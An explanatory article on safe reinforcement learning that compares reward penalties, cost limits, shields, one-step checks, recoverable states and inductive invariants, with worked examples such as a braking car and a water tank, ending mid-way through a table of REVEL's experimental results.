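# Neurosymbolic and planning-based methods for avoiding unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

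## Background: learning agents, safety rules and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers apply it to robots and self-driving cars. Outside a simulator, however, the agent's errors can injure someone or wreck a machine. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent such outcomes while the agent still learns its task. Within this field, neurosymbolic methods add explicit rules to what the agent has learned from experience, and planning methods add explicit predictions of where its actions will lead.

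### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone on a grid as an example. The state is the cell the drone occupies, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind makes the outcome uncertain. A drone that flies north from cell 4A reaches 4B with probability *p*, but with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it into 5B, where it hits a building.

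The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ). *S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include every condition that affects what happens next, such as the drone's speed or battery charge.

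A policy π is the function the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, *J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each batch of experience. One of the most common algorithms is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

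The agent usually starts without knowing *P*, so it has to try actions to learn what they do. For example, a robot arm may flail at the start of training.

### Penalties and cost limits

Könighofer and colleagues sort methods for avoiding unsafe actions into three groups. A designer can shape the reward so that unsafe actions score badly, add a separate cost function and limit it, or block unsafe actions at run time.

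Shaping the reward is the simplest of these, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10 and the fine is 100. A careful car completes five trips an hour and earns 50. A reckless car completes ten and crashes once every fifty trips on average, so it earns 100 an hour and loses 20 in fines, which leaves 80. Reckless driving earns more until the fine reaches 250, and the designer cannot work out that figure in advance without knowing how fast and how dangerous reckless driving is. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if the penalty is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

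In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to meet it. Formally, the Markov decision process gains a cost function *C* and a limit *d*, and training looks for the policy with the highest *J*(π) among those whose expected total cost *J*_C(π) is at most *d*. Lagrangian methods do this with an adjustable penalty weight λ ≥ 0. They update the policy to increase *J*(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*), while raising λ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. PPO with this addition is called PPO-Lagrangian.

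Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the CPO algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Each update considers only policies that are close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within the limit *d*. The paper proves that the expected cost after an update exceeds *d* by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, δ caps how far one update may move the policy, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε.

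Neither penalties nor cost limits prevent violations during training, because nothing checks the policy's chosen action before the agent takes it. The agent receives the penalty or cost only after a collision, so the algorithm learns that the action was bad only by colliding. Ray and colleagues write that standard algorithms that learn without a model or stored past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

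For their benchmark, Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots on 18 tasks, such as reaching a goal among hazards, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over this limit was 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it earned only 24% of PPO's reward. Over the whole of training, its rate of unsafe steps was still about a quarter of PPO's. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward, but its excess was 59% of PPO's, a poor result that Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors.

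A policy that meets such a limit may still be unsafe 25 times per episode. The limit applies to the average across episodes, so an agent also meets it if it spends 625 steps of one episode in hazards and none in the next 24.

These results date from 2019, but the methods remain standard. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Lagrangian methods and CPO alongside shields. Lagrangian methods still offer no formal guarantee during training or for the finished policy, according to *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), and CPO and its relatives offer no formal guarantee that a given update is safe, even late in training. Their advantage is that they need no model of the environment, so *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sees high potential for them where unsafe actions do little damage.

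### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks, replaces or reweights a policy's actions according to a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from work on reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs) and described two places to put a shield.

A preemptive shield acts before the agent decides. At each step, it reads the current state, removes the unsafe actions from those available, and passes the rest to the agent. The agent picks one, the environment carries it out, and learning continues as usual. In still air, a drone with a building directly to its east would be offered only north, south and west.

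A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it. It passes safe actions to the environment and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

The choice between preemptive and post-posed shields depends partly on software. A preemptive shield lets the learning algorithm choose the final action, but the algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, as one version of PPO does. A post-posed shield works with almost any algorithm, and even with an already trained policy. But when it replaces an action during training, the reward reflects the substitute rather than the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle this: punish the rejected action, or give it the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, the shield has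 to stay in place after training. A punished agent may still propose some unsafe actions, and an agent given the substitute's reward may come to favour an unsafe action because the shield always replaces it with a safe one.

Whether penalising an agent for unsafe actions helps seems to depend on the task. Krasowski and colleagues tested several ways of altering unsafe actions on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, the penalised agents settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty.

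Shielding can speed up learning. In a simulated driving task by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car with a shield learned faster than one without and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. The shield took two seconds to compute. But a shield can also hinder learning, because an agent kept out of large parts of its environment may never discover the best policy. The effect therefore largely depends on the shield's permissiveness, meaning how much safe behaviour it allows.

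### What a guarantee covers

A worst-case guarantee means that no sequence of events allowed by the environment model can take the agent into an unsafe state. The environment model is a description, given or learned, of which states may follow each action. To obtain the guarantee, the designer treats the environment as an opponent. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the model assumes that a second drone tries to ram the first. The shielded agent never violated the specification, and it learned its delivery route in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent took to reach a similar reward.

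A statistical guarantee instead bounds the probability of an unsafe outcome. In the review's other demonstration, the wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5% per step. The shield blocks an action if the chance of a crash within 20 steps would exceed a threshold even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. With the threshold at zero, the drone flew around a building and collected less reward. At 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly more distance from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield. A worst-case guarantee can therefore reduce reward where the worst case is rare, and in some environments it is impossible because every action carries some risk.

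The probability in a statistical guarantee may also concern the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for an environment whose transition probabilities the agent has to learn. The shield uses a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. It is safe "with high confidence", where the confidence refers to how well the data determine the environment's probabilities. For example, the risk that the wind was measured badly is separate from the risk that the wind hits the drone.

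Worst-case guarantees depend just as much on the model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot protect against dangers missing from its model. Even if a shield keeps the drone out of every state marked "collision", the drone could still hit a building that its camera fails to recognise.

Guarantees also differ in when they apply. An engineer can train a policy in a simulator, allow any number of crashes, and verify only the final policy. An agent that learns on a public road or beside factory workers has to be safe from the first step. Safety during training can conflict with the safety of the final policy, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for environments with unknown probabilities. Cautious exploration keeps violations during training low, but it may also keep the agent from discovering a faster and safer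 route. An action may look risky only because the agent has little data on it, and the agent has to take it to find out whether it is safe.

### Neurosymbolic methods and planning

A neurosymbolic method combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or verified programs. For example, a neural network can learn to drive smoothly, which is hard to write down as rules, while a shield enforces the rule against running red lights, which people can state exactly. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a survey by Acharya, Raza and colleagues (2023), divides the field into three groups. In the first, networks narrow the search for a symbolic system. In the second, symbolic knowledge guides a network that makes the final decision. In the third, the two alternate. A preemptive shield fits the second group, but a post-posed shield fits less neatly because its symbolic part decides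 last.

Planning means choosing or checking an action by using a model of the environment to predict its consequences over several future steps. The number of steps is called the horizon. Planning does not require logical formulas. For example, a car is planning if it simulates the next five seconds of traffic before changing lanes and cancels the lane change if a simulation ends in a collision.

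A method can be both symbolic and planning-based, as in the hot-water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues. The level must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The specification expresses these requirements as symbolic rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold now, next or always. An algorithm uses the rules and a coarse model of the tank to compute the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. This limit comes from planning three seconds ahead. Opening the valve at 94 litres would do no harm in the next second, but it would then have to stay open for at least three seconds, and full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

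A check that looked only one second ahead would have allowed the valve to open at 94 litres. More generally, a rule that considers only the next step can allow an action that makes an accident unavoidable. Is combining neural policies with symbolic reasoning enough to prevent this, or is planning further ahead necessary? How much modelling effort and computing time does each approach require, and how much does it reduce task performance?

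## What a one-step rule can miss

A one-step rule blocks an action only if the next state would itself be unsafe. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows action *a* in state *s*, and let *U* be the set of unsafe states. The rule allows *a* exactly when *T*(*s*, *a*) is outside *U*. If an action has several possible outcomes, all of them must be outside *U*.

A one-step rule needs only a list of unsafe states and a one-step prediction. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, observe that probabilistic logic shields, one family of shields, typically look only one or a few steps ahead. In their example, a car accelerates towards a green light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but the car may be too close to stop when the light turns red.

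A state is safe if it is outside *U*, and the one-step rule checks only whether the next state is safe. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions from it avoids *U* forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is recoverable, so an action can be unsafe even when the next state is safe. The agent may still enter *U* after a safe action, because the policy may not choose the later actions that would avoid it.

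*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls recoverable states "viable". Roboticists use "inevitable collision state", a concept from the paper *Inevitable collision states*, for a state from which every path ends in a crash. Some authors use "recoverable" more narrowly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), whether a state is recoverable depends on a particular backup controller and a fixed number of steps. If a car could steer around an obstacle but its backup controller only brakes, its state may be recoverable in the general sense but not in this narrower one.

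### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall and moves toward it at speed *v*, which cannot fall below zero. At each step the car changes its speed by *a* = −1, 0 or +1. The new speed is *v*′ = *v* + *a*, the new distance is *d*′ = *d* − *v*′, and the car crashes if *d*′ is below zero.

At *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, the one-step rule allows all three actions, since they leave distances of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows what happens after each action if the car then brakes as hard as it can. No other continuation does better, because full braking leaves the most distance at every later step.

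| First action | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | *v* = 4, *d* = 1 | *v* = 3, *d* = −2, crash | |
| Coast | *v* = 3, *d* = 2 | *v* = 2, *d* = 0 | *v* = 1, *d* = −1, crash |
| Brake | *v* = 2, *d* = 3 | *v* = 1, *d* = 2 | *v* = 0, *d* = 2, stopped |

A two-step check rules out accelerating, but only a three-step check rules out coasting. Braking is the only safe action, and if the car keeps braking, it stops with distance 2 left. Its later actions must also be safe, but the one-step rule would let it brake once and then accelerate, reaching the wall with *d* = 0 and *v* = 3.

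The one-step rule detects the danger only after the car has accelerated to *v* = 4 with *d* = 1, when all three actions lead to a crash and the rule blocks them all. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes the same problem in shields built for a fixed horizon. In some environments, actions that the shield allows are certain to lead to "stuck states", where it allows no action. According to the paper, it is reasonable to assume that a system which can abort or hand over to manual control will do so at that point. That would not help here, because a human driver who took over at speed 4, one unit from the wall, would also crash.

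The number of steps a check must cover grows with the car's speed. After an action that leaves the car at speed *v*′, full braking moves it by *v*′ − 1, then *v*′ − 2, and so on down to 1. The crash can come as late as the last of these moves, so the check has to cover *v*′ steps, counting the original action. For example, coasting at speed 10 is safe from distance 55 but not from 54. From 54, coasting leaves the car 44 from the wall. It covers exactly that distance in the next eight steps of full braking, then hits the wall on the last move, at step ten. A nine-step check would miss this crash and allow the car to coast.

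*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) states that, in continuous time, a vehicle with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*_max needs time *v*/*a*_max and distance *v*²/(2*a*_max) to stop. Braking at 8 m/s², a car stops in about 1.7 seconds and 12 metres from 50 km/h, and in about 3.5 seconds and 48 metres from 100 km/h. If its controller makes ten decisions a second, the horizon has to grow from 18 steps to 35 to cover the stop.

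### From a horizon to a penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, base a safety guarantee on the length of this delay. They assume a deterministic environment and ask the designer to specify only the unsafe states, because listing the unrecoverable ones as well would require knowing how the environment behaves. They also assume that there is a number *H* such that, from any unrecoverable state, every sequence of *H* actions enters an unsafe state. In the car example, *H* is 9 if the top speed is 10. Without a top speed, no such number exists. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses similar definitions and the same kind of assumption.

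Thomas and colleagues then change the rewards. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −*C* at every step from then on. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max. At best, an unsafe action earns *r*_max for *H* steps before the penalties begin, which is worth

[*r*_max(1 − γ^*H*) − *C*γ^*H*] / (1 − γ).

At worst, a safe action earns *r*_min for ever, which is worth *r*_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always worth more if

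*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min)/γ^*H* − *r*_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty *C* must exceed 0.11 for a horizon of 10, 1.7 for a horizon of 100 and 151 for a horizon of 500. It grows exponentially with the horizon because discounting shrinks distant penalties. The proof contains a small error because its *H* steps start from the action, while those in the assumption start from the state after it. Replacing *H* with *H* + 1 in the formula corrects this and raises the first figure to 0.12.

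The formula partly solves the problem of setting the self-driving car's collision penalty, since the designer needs to know only the range of rewards, the discount factor and *H*. But the result applies to the optimal policy, and an agent that is still learning can take unsafe actions however large the penalty is.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) adapts a penalty of this kind to irreversible states. The penalty starts as soon as the agent enters such a state, so there is no delay to discount, and a reward even slightly below *r*_min is enough, as the formula also gives for *H* = 0. But the algorithm has to know which states are irreversible.

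Thomas and colleagues also prove a result for agents that must learn how the environment behaves. Suppose a learned model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent can then value each action by its worst predicted outcome, and any action whose value is at least *r*_min/(1 − γ) is safe. In states unlike those in the model's training data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold.

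Their practical algorithm, SMBPO, departs from this proof by averaging several neural networks' predictions of the future, because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore well. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their head. SMBPO matched or exceeded the reward of four safe-learning methods that use no environment model, with a fraction of their violations. Predicting ten steps ahead worked slightly better than predicting five. Still longer predictions can be less accurate, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction and the errors accumulate.

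### Where delayed danger comes from

Momentum is the source of danger in the car example. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) points out that a car parked a metre from a wall is in no danger, whereas a fast one at the same spot is deadly. If the car could stop instantly, every position short of the wall would be recoverable. Limited braking makes some of these positions unrecoverable, and a stricter limit, perhaps to protect passengers from injury, adds more. In a car-racing test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), one shield whose inputs left out momentum led to 18% more violations than no shield.

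Even at low speed, an irreversible move can lead to an accident several steps later. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) describe a hypothetical robot in a factory with two vats of acid. By looking two squares ahead, the robot can avoid the nearer vat, but it cannot tell that a conveyor belt beside it leads to the other one. Once on the belt, it cannot get off, so how far ahead it must look depends on the belt's length.

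Some irreversible moves never lead to a visible accident. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. This can make the puzzle permanently unsolvable, as *PACE* (2026) notes, but the player can keep walking around indefinitely. A check for collisions alone would miss this mistake at any horizon, so the specification would have to require that the puzzle remain solvable.

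Other agents and moving objects can make a state unrecoverable while the agent stands still. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, places a robot in a trash compactor whose plate closes at constant speed. Suppose the plate arrives in 10 seconds, the nearest exit is 4 seconds away, and the robot takes 1 second to decide where to go. If the robot waits, it touches nothing for 10 seconds, but after 6 seconds it can no longer escape. It has to look at least 5 seconds ahead because it needs that long to decide and leave. If the plate is very wide and slow, the exit may be minutes away, so the required horizon has no upper limit.

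Checking each obstacle separately can also fail. Fraichard adds a second plate behind the first, slightly offset. From some positions, the robot could avoid either plate alone, but avoiding the first leaves it unable to avoid the second.

These cases limit how widely the assumption of Thomas and colleagues applies. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian, with the car's stopping time as the horizon. According to Fraichard (2007), the stopping time is enough when nothing else moves. But if an object approaches at the car's own speed, the gap needed to avoid it is four times the braking distance, because the car has to stop and then accelerate in reverse to the same speed. Fraichard concludes that, in general, an agent among moving objects has to reason over an infinite horizon.

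The same paper examines robots that guided visitors through museums. Their collision-avoidance software treated moving people as stationary, yet the robots had worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectures that the people kept out of the robots' way. If so, a good safety record among attentive people is weak evidence that a robot's safety check looks far enough ahead.

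### Would a better rule be enough?

One could object that the fault lies in how the rule is written, since it checks only whether the car is about to touch the wall. A better rule would require the car to keep enough distance to brake, and the car could still check it one step at a time.

The objection is correct, provided the rule describes recoverable states and not just safe ones. From any recoverable state, at least one action leads to another recoverable state. If the rule allows only such actions, the agent always has an allowed action and never enters an unsafe state. In the car example, the rule compares the remaining distance with the braking distance. It blocks accelerating and coasting at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3 without simulating further steps.

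A cruder rule can also work, but it reduces performance. A car that never exceeds speed 1 can always stop in time, but starting from rest at distance 49, it takes 49 steps to reach the wall. A car allowed to enter any recoverable state, meaning any state from which it can still stop in time, can accelerate to speed 7, slow down again and arrive in 13 steps.

Recoverable states are hard to find. When the environment model is finite, an algorithm can find them by working backwards, as the one by Cano and colleagues does. It marks every state in which all actions violate the specification. Next it removes the actions that lead to marked states, marks any state that has no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the car, the first states it marks include *d* = 1, *v* = 4 and *d* = 0, *v* = 2. Then it marks *d* = 2, *v* = 3, where braking leads to a marked state and the other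 actions cause a crash. At *d* = 5, *v* = 3, accelerating and coasting both lead to marked states, so only braking remains.

This computation covers the whole future of every state in advance, so that the check at run time can be short. The time it takes rises steeply as the model becomes more detailed. Cano and colleagues computed shields for a vehicle on a grid of about 540 by 120 cells, with limits on speed, acceleration and two further derivatives of position. Their fastest algorithm took 24 seconds on a laptop, and the two others exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a higher top speed and looser limits, none of the three finished in time.

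An agent can also try to learn which states are recoverable. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give the agent a reward of 1 for every step without a violation and end the episode when one occurs. With γ = 0.99, a recoverable state is worth 100 under the best policy, and a state from which a violation must follow within 10 steps is worth at most 9.6. Subtracting a threshold between these two numbers from each state's value gives a score *h* that is negative in unsafe and unrecoverable states. From any state where *h* is zero or more, some action keeps *h* at zero or more. A score that is negative in every unsafe state and declines no faster than a set rate under some action is called a control barrier function. Checking it one step ahead protects the agent indefinitely.

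This reasoning works only if the learned values are close enough to the true ones, which good task performance does not ensure. Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. A plain network averaged 493 steps, but its score met both conditions for a barrier function in only 48% of the states they sampled. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised that share to 75% but lowered the share of states the network classed as safe from 77% to 48%.

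## Invariants: a one-step check that covers the whole future

The car's braking-distance rule works because it compares the next state with a set of states that the car never has to leave. Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, give three conditions for a set φ to be an inductive invariant of a policy *g*:

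1. φ contains every state in which the agent may start.
2. φ contains no unsafe state.
3. If the agent is in φ and follows *g*, every state it might reach in the next step is also in φ.

An agent that follows *g* therefore starts in φ and never leaves it, so it never enters an unsafe state. This holds for any number of steps, although no condition involves more than one.

### The braking car again

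For the car approaching a wall, suppose speeds and distances are whole numbers. Let *g* be full braking and let φ be the set of states with *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2. The right-hand side equals (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1, the distance the car covers while it brakes to a stop.

The first condition holds for a car that starts at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, because 5 is more than 3. The second holds because *v*(*v* − 1)/2 is never negative, so every state in φ has *d* ≥ 0. For the third, take any state in φ with *v* ≥ 1. Braking gives *v*′ = *v* − 1 and *d*′ = *d* − (*v* − 1), so

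*d*′ ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2 − (*v* − 1) = (*v* − 1)(*v* − 2)/2 = *v*′(*v*′ − 1)/2,

and the new state is in φ too. A car with *v* = 0 stays where it is.

A car that only brakes is safe but useless. Now let a neural network propose the actions. If the proposed action leads to a state in φ, the car takes it, and otherwise the car brakes. At *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, the check gives these results:

| Proposed action | Next state | Distance needed to stop | Result |
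|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | *v* = 4, *d* = 1 | 6 | Rejected |
| Coast | *v* = 3, *d* = 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| Brake | *v* = 2, *d* = 3 | 1 | Allowed |

A check for collisions alone had to look three steps ahead to reject coasting here, and ten steps ahead at speed 10 and distance 54. In the second case, the invariant rejects coasting with one comparison, because the car would be 44 from the wall and would need 45 to stop.

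The car stays in φ forever, because braking keeps it there whenever the network's action would not. This holds regardless of how good the network is.

In this example, φ contains every recoverable state, so the check never blocks a safe action. A smaller set, the states with *v* ≤ 1 and *d* ≥ 0, also satisfies the second and third conditions, but it imposes the speed limit under which the car needed 49 steps to reach the wall instead of 13. A weak backup policy also makes the check more restrictive. A controller that brakes half as hard needs about twice the distance to stop, so a check based on it intervenes earlier. It is therefore difficult to find an invariant that is both correct and large.

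### Invariants proved by experts

An expert can write the invariant down and prove it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines such proofs with reinforcement learning. The expert describes a controller and its physical surroundings in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that interact with differential equations. The description specifies which actions are acceptable in each state but deliberately leaves the choice among them open. Once the expert has proved that every such choice is safe, software can turn the description into a monitor, a short test that the learning agent's actions must pass.

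Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before position *e*. The train is at position *x* with speed *v*. At least every *T* seconds, it chooses between braking at rate *B* and accelerating at rate *A*. The invariant is *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*, the continuous version of the car's. The monitor always allows braking, and it allows acceleration only if

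*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers during one period of acceleration, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and decides once a second. It needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes immediately, but it may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres remain. The proof covers both the decisions and every moment between them.

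Fulton and Platzer proved that their agent keeps the safety guarantee while it learns, and tested it on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance. If the agent detects that the world is behaving differently from the model, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states the model covers.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applies such monitors to agents that learn from images. An object detector estimates where the obstacles are, and the monitor subtracts an upper bound on the detector's error from the available distance. When the monitor rejects an action, the system picks a safe action at random. The agents entered no unsafe state in four simulated environments. The safety proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds the bound.

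At run time these monitors only evaluate a formula, which takes very little computing. Most of the effort comes earlier, when someone has to model the system, guess an invariant and prove it. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof and can complete many steps automatically.

### Computing a shield as a game

If the model is finite, an algorithm can find the invariant. Alshiekh and colleagues start from two inputs, a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. For the hot-water tank, part of the specification is

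G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more seconds. The algorithm translates the whole specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Its state records the history the shield needs to enforce the rules, such as how long ago the valve switched.

An abstraction is a coarse model that allows everything the real environment might do. The tank's abstraction describes how far the water level can rise or fall in a second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn but which does not affect safety.

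The algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state pairs an automaton state with an abstraction state, which gives 602 states for the tank. At each turn, the environment chooses the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the play ever breaks the specification.

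The algorithm solves the game with the same backward search that finds the car's recoverable states, but it treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with the set *W* of all states that do not already break the specification and repeatedly removes those in which the environment can leave the agent with no action that keeps it in *W*. The final *W* is the largest invariant any controller could have in this model. For the car, it is the set *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

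The finished shield allows an action exactly when the next state is certain to be in *W*. In the tank example, the tank must never run dry, and a closed valve stays closed for at least three seconds, during which 3 litres could drain away. The shield therefore stops the valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. The real environment may be less dangerous than that one, so a coarse abstraction can still cause unnecessary interventions. The abstraction also has to be correct. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield then allows every action.

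An abstraction can be far simpler than the environment. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and sees only images of the screen. The shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had rescued. The shield made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score.

### Why larger models are difficult

The number of states in the game can be as large as the number in the automaton times the number in the abstraction, and each new variable multiplies the number in the abstraction. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million cells, and the six variables for a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions give a trillion. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes the computation as exponential in the number of state and action dimensions.

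Larger cells reduce the number of states but make the shield more cautious. If a car can stop in time from some positions in a ten-metre cell but not from others, the algorithm has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the abstraction for a robot with three state variables took 2 minutes 12 seconds with cells 0.10 units wide and 9 minutes 35 seconds with cells 0.06 units wide.

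Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, reduce the time needed to compute a shield by dividing the model into smaller ones that share information about their states and actions and can be processed in parallel. Carr et al. found that this made the computation more efficient and the shields no less effective. Dividing the model presumably helps most when the environment consists of loosely connected areas, such as rooms joined by doors.

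### REVEL: a shield that improves during training

Anderson and colleagues designed their system, REVEL, for tasks in which states and actions vary continuously. It combines a neural network *f*, a simple controller *g* and an invariant φ of *g*. It also needs a worst-case model *P*#, which gives the set of all states that might follow an action. In state *s*, the policy is

if *P*#(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ⊆ φ, then take *f*(*s*); otherwise take *g*(*s*).

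This is the car's rule with a more general model and controller. If every possible result of the network's action lies in φ, the agent takes that action. If not, it follows *g*, which is certain to keep the agent in φ.

The policy is safe whatever the network proposes, so nobody has to verify the network. This saves a lot of computation, because verifying a network requires proving a statement about infinitely many inputs, and each training update produces a new network. According to Anderson and colleagues, state-of-the-art tools could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

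The controller *g* is much easier to verify because it divides the states into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its action is a linear function of the state. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It starts with a box around the initial states and repeatedly computes a new box that contains every state reachable in one step from the previous box. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe. The verifier never accepts an unsafe controller, but it may fail to prove that a safe one is safe, because the boxes also contain states that the agent can never reach.

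Training begins with a controller and an invariant that a person has supplied, and then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** A neural network learns to imitate the current controller *g*. Together with *g* and φ, it forms a policy of the kind above.
2. **Update.** Reinforcement learning improves the network. The controller and the invariant stay the same, so every intermediate policy is safe.
3. **Project.** The algorithm searches for a new simple controller that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible, and proves it safe. This controller and its invariant replace the old ones.

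The projection is the difficult step. The algorithm splits one of the controller's regions in two and fits a linear controller to each half by gradient descent, which makes a series of small adjustments to its parameters. Before each adjustment, the verifier finds a range around the current parameter values in which every controller is safe. If the adjustment takes the parameters outside that range, the algorithm moves them to the nearest point inside it. The verifier therefore has to check only controllers close to those the search passes through.

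The projection lets the shield adapt to what the network has learned, which a shield built in advance cannot do. Frequent interventions slow learning because, when *g* acts, the outcome doesn't show how the network's own choice would have turned out. The paper's bound on how far the controllers fall short of the best one, on average, grows with the probability of an intervention.

### REVEL's experiments

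Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with three alternatives on ten simulated tasks. The first was DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, with a penalty for safety violations added to the reward. The second was CPO with its cost limit lowered from 25 to 1, and the third was a version of REVEL that kept its original shield.

The table gives the average number of violations per run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL spent updating its network and its shield.

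| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network updates (s) | Shield updates (s) | Time spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% |
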